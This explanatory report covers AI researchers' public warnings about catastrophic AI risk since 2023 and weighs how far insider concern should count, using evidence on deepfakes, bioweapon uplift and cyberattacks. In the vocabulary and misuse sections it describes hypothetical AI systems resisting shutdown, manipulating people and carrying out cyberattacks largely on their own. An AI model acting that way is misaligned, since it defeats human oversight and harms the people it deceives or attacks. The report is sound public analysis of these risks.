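# AI researchers' public warnings since 2023, and how much weight insider concern deserves

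## What is an insider warning, and what had AI systems become by 2023?

Since 2023, many people who build artificial intelligence have warned publicly that it could cause a catastrophe, and some have warned that it could cause human extinction. An insider warning is a public warning of this kind from an insider, meaning someone who builds, trains or tests advanced AI systems, or recently did. Outsiders judge the risk without such direct work, and they include scholars of other fields, professional forecasters and ordinary voters. Many insiders work or used to work at frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable models.

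The warnings started an argument about expertise. People who work with a technology every day may know things about it that nobody else can, but their salaries, shares and reputations may also bias their judgment. Even if they judge a danger well, that does not give them the right to decide what society does about it.

Most of the argument concerns one kind of software, the large language model.

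### How a large language model works

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. It is built around a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections whose strengths engineers call weights. The network learns rules of grammar and facts of chemistry from examples, without anyone writing them in. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides this learning process into stages.

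Pre-training is the expensive stage. Samuel Bowman, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, likens it to a phone's autocomplete. His paper *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) describes a network that takes in a text one word at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next word. The training procedure then shifts the weights slightly so that the actual next word would get a higher probability in a similar context. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens of thousands of specialised chips.

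This first stage of training produces a "base model", which continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. For ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) had people write sample conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant. In other conversations, the trainers ranked several alternative answers from best to worst. OpenAI used the rankings to build a scoring program that imitated the trainers' preferences, then adjusted the model until its answers scored well. Engineers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback.

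Engineers can calculate beforehand how much a model's predictions will improve with more computing power, more data and a larger model. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the formula L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is the model's error in predicting text, C is the computing power used in training, and a, b and c are constants that engineers estimate from small models. As C grows, the error falls towards c. OpenAI accurately forecast GPT-4's final error shortly after the training run began, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power.

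The other fact is that this number is a poor guide to what the model will be able to do. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected abilities that were absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, and nobody could have predicted them by extending the trend from the small models. A company that pays for a bigger model is therefore, in Bowman's phrase, "buying a mystery box". His best example is GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020. It could solve harder problems if users asked it to write out its reasoning, but people discovered this only months after OpenAI put the model into wide use. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) makes the stronger claim that even after training, a model's creators may not know about most of its capabilities, including harmful ones.

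The makers also couldn't check by looking inside a model. A model of this size has hundreds of billions of connections, and Bowman wrote that no technique available in early 2023 could satisfactorily show what knowledge, reasoning or goals a model used to produce an answer. So the builders learned about these systems largely by watching what they did, though they had more time and better equipment for this than outsiders had.

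### ChatGPT and GPT-4

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, as a free "research preview". The programmer Willison (2023) quotes a press account of a betting pool in which OpenAI staff guessed how many people would use it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000. More than a million people tried it within five days, and Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, reported that this surprised the company's executives. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he would have expected about a tenth of the excitement.

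That surprise was about demand. The company had known the technology for months, since the underlying model, from the GPT-3.5 series, had finished training early in 2022. Researchers elsewhere were surprised by the technology's competence, and their surprise contributed to the warnings.

Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, the method behind all these systems. In an August 2023 blog post, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio wrote that when ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, its command of language impressed him more than its mistakes did. He told WNYC Studios that most AI researchers had expected AI to reach that level in perhaps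 10 or 20 years.

GPT-4 followed in March 2023. OpenAI reported that it scored in the top 10% of test-takers on a simulated bar exam, the test that American lawyers must pass, while GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom 10%. This comparison became famous, but it overstated GPT-4's performance. A reanalysis by a researcher named Martinez, summarised in *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), placed GPT-4 at the 68th percentile of people who sat the exam in July and at the 45th among qualified attorneys. GPT-4 also solved only 3 of 45 hard programming exercises, ranked below the 5th percentile in competitive programming, and still "hallucinated", meaning it stated falsehoods fluently.

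Even on the less flattering figures, the jump from one model to the next was large, and it seemed to have required few new ideas. Bengio thought it likely that the design had not fundamentally changed, and that OpenAI had mostly used more computing power and more or better data. If so, the next jump might not need a new discovery either. He had thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, but he now estimated 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. Hinton also changed his mind. In an interview that Fortune (2023) reported, he said GPT-4 "eclipses a person" in general knowledge, though he thought it was worse than people at reasoning. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had taken a two-year post at OpenAI, wrote in *On being wrong about AI* that even with hindsight he knew of no principle by which he should have predicted what happened.

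AI systems have since become far more capable than GPT-4. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which used evidence from before December 2025, listed projects of several days and mathematics that needs new insight among the things AI could not yet do. As of December 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved long-standing open problems in mathematics.

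### The vocabulary of the warnings

The gravest warnings concern existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses "catastrophic" for events that strike roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow an eventual recovery, and "existential" for those that allow no recovery. By these definitions, the Black Death was catastrophic but not existential. Public debate often blurs the two terms, so a warning about catastrophe may be reported as a warning about extinction.

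Warnings also differ in whether the harm they describe requires bad intentions. Misuse is harm by people who deliberately use an AI system for bad ends, such as designing a pathogen or breaking into a power company's computers. The system may work exactly as its makers planned. Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems pursue aims that people did not intend and can no longer correct. It can happen without anyone wishing harm. Grey and Segerie use the term "systemic" for dangers that fit neither description, such as mass unemployment or the slow concentration of power in a few firms.

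Alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend, is harder than it sounds. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, given to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, Bengio (2023) compared it to drafting a contract. No client can list every circumstance in advance, so a contractor can follow the agreement's wording and still defeat its purpose. Bengio also explained how a harmless goal might lead to loss of control. A sufficiently capable system might resist being switched off, because it could not reach its goal, whatever that was, once it was off. He was most worried about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task.

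Researchers have an informal name, p(doom), for a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The figure is an opinion rather than a measurement, and two people who both answer "10%" may disagree a good deal, because one may mean extinction by 2050 and the other any permanent loss of human control, at any date.

### Five groups of insiders

Newspapers apply the word "insider" to people in quite different positions. It helps to ask what each of them can see and what they stand to gain or lose financially.

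Academic pioneers such as Bengio did the research the industry is built on. He has trained neural networks since the 1980s, but he first encountered ChatGPT and GPT-4 when the public did. His remark that the design had probably not changed was an educated guess, because OpenAI had published nothing about GPT-4's size, hardware or training data, citing competition and safety. He works at a university, so his income does not depend on selling AI, but by his own account the value of his life's work was at stake.

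Researchers at AI companies see more than outsiders do, and see it earlier. Sébastien Bubeck of Microsoft used GPT-4 before its release and recalled on Microsoft's podcast *AI Frontiers* that he felt lucky to be among the first people to try it. He said he was excited at first and felt some worry a few days later. Microsoft had also invested heavily in OpenAI, which made GPT-4. According to documents Kahn saw, Microsoft was to receive 75% of OpenAI's profits until it had recovered a $13 billion investment.

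Former staff remember what they saw inside a company, but they lose access to it and their knowledge goes out of date. Fortune reported that Hinton joined Google in 2013, when it bought his company for $44 million. He resigned in spring 2023 specifically so that he could speak about the dangers of AI, according to WHYY's *4 dangers that most worry AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton*. He had already made money from the technology, and he gave up a prominent job to criticise it. He is also an academic pioneer, and such overlaps are common. Bowman, for example, held university and company posts at the same time.

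Executives can ask to see anything in the company, though they often depend on others to interpret it. Kahn described Altman as better known for business sense than for engineering. In January 2023, Altman said at a venture-capital event that the worst case for AI was "lights-out for all of us". That month, OpenAI was arranging up to $10 billion of new investment from Microsoft, and investors were competing for shares held by its executives, employees and founders, at a reported valuation of $29 billion. Even an executive who owns no shares has a position that depends on how well the firm does.

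Safety researchers outside the companies work at universities, charities and testing organisations. One of them, Charbel-Raphael Segerie of the French Center for AI Safety, wrote *The AI Risk Spectrum* with Markov Grey. The paper surveys published research and recorded incidents. These researchers have no AI product to sell, though an organisation that exists to reduce a danger depends on others taking that danger seriously. Their access varies widely. Some test unreleased models under agreements with the companies, which makes them full insiders. Others work only from published evidence and are closer to outsiders, since the public learns little about the models that companies use internally.

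### Four things a warning can contain

A single warning often contains several kinds of claim, and each kind needs different evidence. The sentences in quotation marks here are invented.

1. A report of something seen: "In a test last month, our model used a password that we had told it not to touch." Other witnesses or the computer's logs could confirm this or refute it.
2. A report of what colleagues believe: "Most people on my team think we are moving too fast to be safe." A survey of the team could check that. It would show what they think, and leave open whether they are right.
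3. A forecast: "Within ten years an AI system will be able to shut down a country's power grid on its own." Nobody can check it today. A listener can examine the argument for it, or ask how the speaker's earlier forecasts turned out.
4. A policy demand: "Governments should forbid the training of any larger model until its makers can prove it safe." This rests on a forecast and also on a judgment about which risks are worth which costs, and time in a laboratory gives nobody special authority over the second part.

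Real warnings combine these kinds of statement. In his Senate testimony, Bengio observed that ChatGPT could now feel human to many people who talked to it. He also reported that Hinton and LeCun shared his new view of when human-level AI might arrive, a claim that could be checked by asking them. He forecast that loss of control might become possible in as little as a few years, and he asked governments to ban powerful systems that are not convincingly safe. A senator could accept the observation and still reject the ban, or doubt the forecast and support the ban as a precaution.

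Some insiders deliberately separate their claims about AI from demands for action. Bowman gave evidence for each of his eight claims and said that, to the best of his understanding, they were fairly common views among the researchers who build these models. He made no demands about how to respond, and wrote that scholars, advocates and lawmakers from outside the technical field should take the lead on that question.

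## Who warned the public about AI in 2023?

The best-known warnings of 2023 came between late March and late July. The first was an open letter that hardly anyone at the leading AI companies signed. By the end of May, the heads of three of those companies had signed a one-sentence statement about human extinction.

### The pause letter

About two weeks after OpenAI announced GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that outsiders could verify. If the labs did not agree quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules for outside experts to audit. The signatories also quoted OpenAI's statement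 that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and said that point had already come.

The letter asked for a limited pause that would let existing products stay on sale and most AI research continue. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) proposed setting the limit at some amount of computing power used in training. According to the FAQs, the institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting Bengio, the heads of several AI charities and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Everyone else first saw the text when the institute asked them to sign it, and some signed without agreeing with all of it.

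The letter is dated March 22 but became news on March 29. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories that day, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI. The text had spread on social media before the planned date, and people maliciously added other people's names to the list, so the institute had to check the prominent names afterwards. The total later passed 31,000.

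Very few of the letter's signatories worked at a frontier AI company. Among the first 1,125, The Decoder found three researchers from DeepMind, one Google developer and nobody from OpenAI. The letter is therefore poor evidence of what the builders of the largest models believed in March 2023. Its scientific standing came mostly from academics such as Bengio and Russell, and no leading lab adopted the pause it called for.

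### Bengio's change of mind

Yoshua Bengio signed an open letter in spring 2023 asking AI companies to slow down. He wrote in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* that he had only a slim hope they would, but he wanted to start a public discussion. He added that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier.

The reasons he gave then mostly concerned misuse and haste. Machines could now pass for people in conversation, which made them useful to anyone who wanted to manipulate voters. Companies had been competing harder since ChatGPT and might abandon their openness. He wrote that it would be "technically wrong" to claim that GPT-4 would become autonomous and threaten humanity, and noted that the letter did not claim this. He also distanced himself from "long-termism", which gives great moral weight to the far future, and insisted that harm to people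 alive today was more tangible.

By the summer, Bengio's emphasis had shifted. In his August blog post, he traced the change back to Russell's *Human Compatible*, which he had read before its publication in 2019. Russell argued that machines more capable than people could be disastrous if their aims differed from ours. Bengio understood the argument intellectually but went on with his work. Human-level AI still seemed remote to him, and the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened. He later described himself as "somehow looking the other way".

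After ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, Yoshua Bengio no longer believed there was plenty of time. This was partly because of his own research. He thought the models were still weak at deliberate reasoning, but he had spent more than two years on a training method that might fix that weakness, so he had grounds to think the gap could close soon. He also accepted Hinton's argument that a machine built on the principles of human intelligence would quickly surpass humans, because computers can share knowledge much faster than people, whose speech carries about 39 bits per second. He then read more of the research on AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

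Bengio had heard the old argument that AI could be dangerous and set it aside, but new evidence of how fast AI was progressing changed his mind. His change of mind shows that the pace surprised one of the people best placed to foresee it. It adds less to the case that powerful AI would escape control, because he took much of that case from Russell and Hinton. The three of them shouldn't count as having discovered the danger independently.

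He told the BBC that the situation was emotionally challenging for people who had built a career and an identity on the idea of doing good. The BBC reported in a headline that he felt "lost" over his life's work, but he says he never said that. He also warned that his own thinking was probably still subject to bias.

### Hinton leaves Google

On May 1 the New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton, then 75, had resigned from Google. Metz (2023), in *'The godfather of AI' leaves Google and warns of danger ahead*, wrote that Hinton had not signed the pause letter. He had also not signed a second letter about the risks of AI, which 19 current and former leaders of an academic society for AI released a few days after the first. He had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he quit.

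Hinton tweeted the same day to correct the many readers who took his resignation as a protest against Google. In the tweet, which CNN quoted, he said he had left so that he could talk about the dangers "without considering how this impacts Google", and that Google had "acted very responsibly". According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs*, he told MIT Technology Review that he couldn't speak that freely while Google paid him. He also thought his praise of the company would be more credible once he had left.

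The correction clarifies what kind of testimony this was. Hinton was making a forecast, not exposing misconduct, and he had no secret test result to report.

He had been making it, more quietly, for some weeks before he left. In March he told CBS that until recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, and that he now thought it might take 20 years or less, as Prakash (2023), in *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google*, recounts. CBS also asked him about the chance that AI could wipe out humanity. His answer, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *The 'Godfather of A.I.' Now Warns of Its Dangers*, was "It's not inconceivable. That's all I'll say." This was a large change from 2021, when he had told graduating students in Mumbai that robots taking over was "a very long way off" and that autonomous weapons frightened him much more. (In May 2023 he gave his old estimate as "30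 to 50 years or even longer". These are a man's recollections of what he used to think, so the mismatch isn't surprising.)

Hinton explained that he had long assumed computer models were weaker than brains, and Metz reports that Hinton thought the early language models handled language less well than people do. In 2022 Google and OpenAI built systems that learned from much more data, and he began to suspect that the machines' method was better in some respects.

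Hinton's main reason for concern was that a company can run many identical copies of a model on different computers, let each copy learn from different material, and then share what each has learned with all the others at once. He told the BBC, in remarks that Fortune reported, that it was as if 10,000 people each knew whatever any one of them had learned. People have to teach one another slowly, by talking and writing. Hinton's experience may have led him to this argument sooner, but an outsider can assess it on its merits, including the large step from "learns faster" to "is dangerous".

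Metz wrote that a part of Hinton regretted his life's work, while headlines left out that qualification. Hinton consoled himself with what he called the normal excuse, that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't. According to The Decoder (2023), the White House, Senator Bernie Sanders and Elon Musk all contacted him after he resigned, though he had no specific solution to offer them.

### The Senate hearing in May

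On May 16 Sam Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee with Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had founded AI companies and was a well-known critic of current AI. The official transcript is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, opened it by playing a recording of software that had cloned his voice reading remarks written by ChatGPT.

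Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. Altman said he was optimistic about jobs and described GPT-4 as "a tool, not a creature". Marcus then pointed out that Altman still hadn't told the senators what his worst fear was, and said he doubted it was unemployment. Altman replied that his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and added that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". He didn't mention extinction, though a statement he signed two weeks later did.

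Altman suggested that the government might license and test models above a certain level of capability, and he supported an international body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Montgomery wanted to regulate particular uses of AI, most strictly the riskiest ones, rather than the technology itself. Marcus asked for a cabinet-level agency and for independent scientists to examine systems before wide release.

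Marcus, by contrast, thought AI was overrated but still dangerous. He told the senators that human-level AI was not close and might be 50 years away. He worried about the systems of 2023 because they were unreliable and persuasive, and because companies were rushing them out. He also asked why anyone should trust companies with so much money at stake.

Senator Richard Durbin said he could not recall large corporations coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them".

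### The one-sentence statement

On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released the shortest of the warnings, the 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Anyone who signed the statement accepted that AI poses some risk of extinction and that reducing this risk deserves global attention. The statement does not cover how extinction might happen, how likely it is, when it might come or what governments should do. A professor could sign it whether they put the risk at 1% this century and wanted more research funding, or put it at 50% within ten years and wanted a ban.

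The center deliberately kept the statement vague. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, told the New York Times that he wanted to unite experts who shared a general concern but disagreed about specific risks and remedies, and that a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*). Hendrycks also called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their worries only in private. On the statement's own page, the center said it wanted to create common knowledge, so that people who took the risk seriously could see how many others did too.

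Hendrycks's team first showed the text to a few prominent experts, including Hinton. It then reached the major labs, where some employees signed it. Roose counted more than 350 signatories on the day of release. The most striking were Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who were each chief executive of a company building the technology the statement warned about. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook, executives from Microsoft, and professors from Chinese universities. The center confirmed the signatures by email or personal contact, which helped it avoid the false names that had appeared on the pause letter.

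The press release also notes that "leaders from Meta have not signed". Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI research, was among those who didn't sign. He disagreed with Bengio and Hinton about the danger, even though, by Bengio's account, he roughly shared their new, shorter estimate of when human-level AI might arrive.

The chief executives who signed the May statement had not signed the pause letter in March, which would have obliged them to stop their most important work. The May statement didn't oblige them to do anything, which is one reason some critics dismissed it as marketing. The center claimed too much when it described the coalition as "establishing" extinction risk as one of the world's most important problems. The signatures showed only that the signatories considered the risk serious. That was still news since, according to Hendrycks, even many people in AI believed there were only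 a handful of "doomers".

### The Senate hearing in July

The same subcommittee heard blunter warnings on July 25 from Amodei, Bengio and Russell. Amodei feared that people could use advanced AI to create dangerous viruses and other bioweapons in as little as two years, according to the Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons*. Bengio wrote in his testimony that he was worried human-level AI might arrive within five years, because scientists, regulators and international organisations would most likely need considerably longer than that to reduce the threats. He asked for investment on the scale of the space programme.

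Russell (2023), in *AI Regulation*, described the problem of control as keeping power, forever, over entities more powerful than ourselves. He wanted a legal right for people to know whether they are dealing with a person or a machine, a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill people, and a compulsory kill switch for systems that break into other computers or copy themselves. Companies would also have to withdraw any system that broke the rules. He told senators that developers had "no excuse" if they objected that this was too hard.

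### The people who had warned before

Russell had worked on the control problem for about ten years. He reminded the senators that Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, had warned in 1951 that machines might eventually take control. He compared humanity's response to answering an email from approaching aliens with an out-of-office message.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, had also been writing about the danger for many years. In July 2009, *First Things*, an American magazine about religion and public life, quoted his essay *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, in which he suggested that two AI designs might differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia. When the pause letter appeared, he argued in *Time* that a pause was not enough.

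The newer voices drew far more attention, in large part because of their timing. Senator Josh Hawley said at the May hearing that the committee could not have held it a year earlier, because the technology had not yet "burst into public consciousness". By 2023 millions of people had used a chatbot, so warnings about AI concerned something they had seen for themselves.

Reputation mattered too. In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, Joshua Rothman of The New Yorker explained that Hinton had kept working on neural networks when nobody thought they would succeed, had turned out to be right, and was now scared. Hinton's change of mind also told listeners more about whether the evidence had changed than another essay from Yudkowsky, whose views they already knew. Hinton had abandoned a view he had stated in public two years earlier, so they could infer that something had changed it. That is a sensible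 reason to pay attention to someone who changes their mind, but it doesn't show that Russell and Yudkowsky had been wrong, or less worth hearing, when fewer people listened.

Governments noticed as well, and in November 2023 Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

| Person | Role at the time | Date in 2023 | Form of warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Professor, University of Montreal | March 29; May 30; July 25 | Pause letter; one-sentence statement; Senate testimony |
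| Stuart Russell | Professor, University of California, Berkeley | March 29; May 30; July 25 | Pause letter; one-sentence statement; Senate testimony |
| Gary Marcus | Emeritus professor, New York University | March 29; May 16 | Pause letter; Senate testimony |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Leaving Google; emeritus professor, University of Toronto | May 1; May 30 | Resignation and interviews; one-sentence statement |
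| Sam Altman | Chief executive, OpenAI | May 16; May 30 | Senate testimony; one-sentence statement |
| Demis Hassabis | Chief executive, Google DeepMind | May 30 | One-sentence statement |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive, Anthropic | May 30; July 25 | One-sentence statement; Senate testimony |

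## What dangers did they name, and which have appeared since?

The one-sentence statement of May 2023 mentioned extinction without describing how it might happen. Its signatories did that elsewhere, and they did not all worry about the same things. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which *Science* published in May 2024, contains the fullest joint list of dangers. Most of its 25 authors were academics, and they included Russell, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. They warned of large-scale social harm, malicious use and an irreversible loss of human control.

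Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, sorted the dangers by when they might arrive. He described misinformation and bias as already present or imminent. In two to three years, he warned, people might be able to misuse AI for large-scale destruction, especially in biology. He put loss of control last and gave no date for it. This order is useful for checking the warnings now, because the two-to-three-year period ended in July 2026.

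### False content and manipulation

When Hinton left Google, he told the New York Times that the average person would "not be able to know what is true anymore". Convincing fakes used to take skill and time. Once a model can make them for almost nothing, one person can do the work of a team of propagandists and write a different message for each reader.

Hinton also feared that AI systems would themselves become good at manipulation. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* describes a May 2023 conference where Hinton said they could learn it from novels and from "everything Machiavelli ever wrote". He thought people wouldn't notice the manipulation if the systems were much smarter than they were.

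Easily made fakes are one of the dangers that have appeared. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, criminals increasingly use deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) for fraud and scams, and people are making more sexual images of others without their consent, mostly of women and girls. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic describes influence operations, scams and other misuse that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The 2023 warnings focused on voters and the public's ability to tell what is true, but the clearest victims in this evidence are private individuals.

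There is less evidence about machine persuasion. Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic had a version without safeguards run a simulated influence campaign. That version scored in a range the company associates with harmful manipulation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports its tests of the model, calls the result inconclusive. The targets were simulated people, and the test appeared to have become too easy to measure further progress.

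### Jobs

The signatories of the pause letter asked whether people should automate away all jobs, "including the fulfilling ones". Bengio and colleagues wrote that companies face pressure to automate when AI systems are faster and cheaper than human workers, because those that don't risk losing to competitors that do. The same pressure pushes companies to stop paying people to check the AI's decisions, so job losses and loss of control could share a cause.

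So far, there is clearer evidence that AI is taking over tasks than that people are losing jobs to it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists labour-market harm as a systemic risk, and CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* describes the disruption as potential.

A company can hand most of its coding to AI and still need its programmers, at least for now. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Claude writes a large majority of the new code in Anthropic's products, yet the company says its research is not yet twice as fast. In September 2026, Anthropic judged its latest model to be well below its human researchers and engineers. Translators and call-centre staff may be at greater risk of losing their jobs, since a model may be able to do more of their work.

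### Biological weapons

Amodei gave a date for his warning about biology, which makes it worth checking closely. He said that some steps in making a biological weapon require specialised knowledge that can't be found on Google or in textbooks. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI models could supply that knowledge. In mid-2023 the models could supply some of it, "incompletely and unreliably".

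He then extrapolated from the growth in AI systems' power, which he measured roughly by multiplying the number of chips used in training, the speed of those chips and the efficiency of the training algorithms. By his figures, the number of chips grew two- to fivefold a year, chip speed doubled every one to two years, and algorithmic efficiency doubled about every year. Together these give growth of roughly 6 to 20 times a year. If progress continued and developers did not put appropriate safeguards in place, he saw a "substantial risk" that within two to three years AI could fill in all the missing steps, making many more people technically able to attempt a large-scale attack.

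The extrapolation is the weak point, because a particular skill can arrive early, late or all at once even when computing power grows smoothly, and because laboratory work also takes hands-on experience.

Amodei's forecast covers the year from July 2025 to July 2026. In May 2025, his company, Anthropic, released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against weapons-related use. Anthropic had not determined that the model needed them, but its Frontier Red Team explained that the company could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop such weapons. Other companies added safeguards that year for similar reasons.

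In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, rated models up to 90% better than human experts at helping people fix failed laboratory experiments. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus when they used AI as when they used the internet alone.

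Having a workable plan is still a long way from making a virus. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices with the laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. Half could use only the internet, while the others could also use leading AI models with some safety filters switched off.

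Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), so AI made no detectable difference to the main result. But people with AI got further through the intermediate steps. The researchers' best estimate was that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

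Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, got a very different result for biology problems that people can solve at a computer. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Nearly 90% of participants also reported little difficulty in getting potentially dangerous information despite the models' safeguards, which is worrying given Amodei's condition. The two studies are consistent if AI supplies knowledge well but manual skill poorly. Both tested models that were out of date by December 2026.

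By September 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The company had changed its threshold for new weapons from whether a model could "significantly help" dangerous actors to whether it can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic accepts that its models may give such actors significant help, so a model that might have crossed the old threshold can fall short of the new one.

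American intelligence agencies were also worried, mainly about states. Anthropic cites their 2026 threat assessment, which lists several states as likely to maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Amodei had been more concerned that AI would let many new people make such weapons.

He was roughly right about the timing but, on the published evidence, overstated the extent, because meaningful help with a known weapon is much less than all the missing pieces. The forecast is also hard to refute because it applied only if safeguards weren't added, and companies did add them. A decisive test would give a determined attacker a model without safeguards, which nobody should do. ASIS International notes that even milder studies may break security laws or treaties. Anthropic made the forecast and also did much of the testing, so AISI's results are a valuable second opinion.

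### Cyberattacks

Amodei suspected that AI would help people break into computers in much the same way, by supplying expertise they didn't have. With hacking, an AI system can also carry out the attack itself, because all the work happens on computers, so the attacker doesn't need the manual skill that the novices in the laboratory trial lacked.

The UK government reported that AI models' success on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025. That year, a model for the first time completed an expert-level task, one that can require ten years of experience. In November 2025, Anthropic said it had stopped the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI (Smith, Fortune, 2025). Less than a year later, the company was blocking some harmless requests to its public model as a precaution because the model's cyber abilities had grown.

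Of the catastrophic misuses in the 2023 warnings, this one has most plainly begun. "First documented" is Anthropic's own description, though. Defenders can use the same skills, and the company sells a tool that searches a customer's code for weaknesses and suggests repairs. It is hard to tell whether attackers or defenders have gained more.

### Autonomous weapons and concentrated power

In May 2023 Hinton spoke of "bad actors who want to build robot soldiers that kill people". Russell asked senators to ban algorithms that can decide to kill. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, a blog post also from May 2023, Bengio warned that an AI system that escaped human control could use autonomous weapons against people, since such weapons can act alone and kill from their first day.

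Armies have moved toward autonomous weapons. In Ukraine, both sides have used drones that can steer themselves through the last part of an attack after jamming cuts the operator's radio link. But a person has usually chosen the target, and these drones are not evidence for Bengio's more distant fear that an AI system might take control of weapons.

The warnings about concentrated power were vaguer. Bengio and colleagues feared that AI could entrench global inequality and that a few powerful actors could use it for pervasive surveillance and mass manipulation. Amodei thought rapid progress in science and engineering could change the balance of power between nations. AI could also concentrate power by making other people's cooperation less necessary. For example, a secret police force would no longer need thousands of clerks to read its files if software could read them. In his blog post, Bengio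 also rejected the idea of a world government that watches every citizen to stop anyone building dangerous AI, because he expected such a government to devote itself to keeping power.

Some of this is visible on a small scale. Anthropic says it disrupted surveillance operations that used Claude. In some countries over half the population uses AI, but AAP estimates that less than 10% does in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Anthropic also restricts Mythos 5.1, the version of its model with looser safeguards, to people and organisations it has vetted. This is a sensible precaution against misuse, but it also means a private company decides who may use some of the most powerful software in the world. None of this shows that AI has made any government harder to remove.

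### Hinton's argument about copies that learn together

Most of the 2023 arguments about extinction held that it would result from people losing control of AI. Hinton's argument about shared learning gave a reason to expect machines to surpass people. He developed it in a Cambridge lecture summarised in CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), and then more fully in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (Hinton, 2023).

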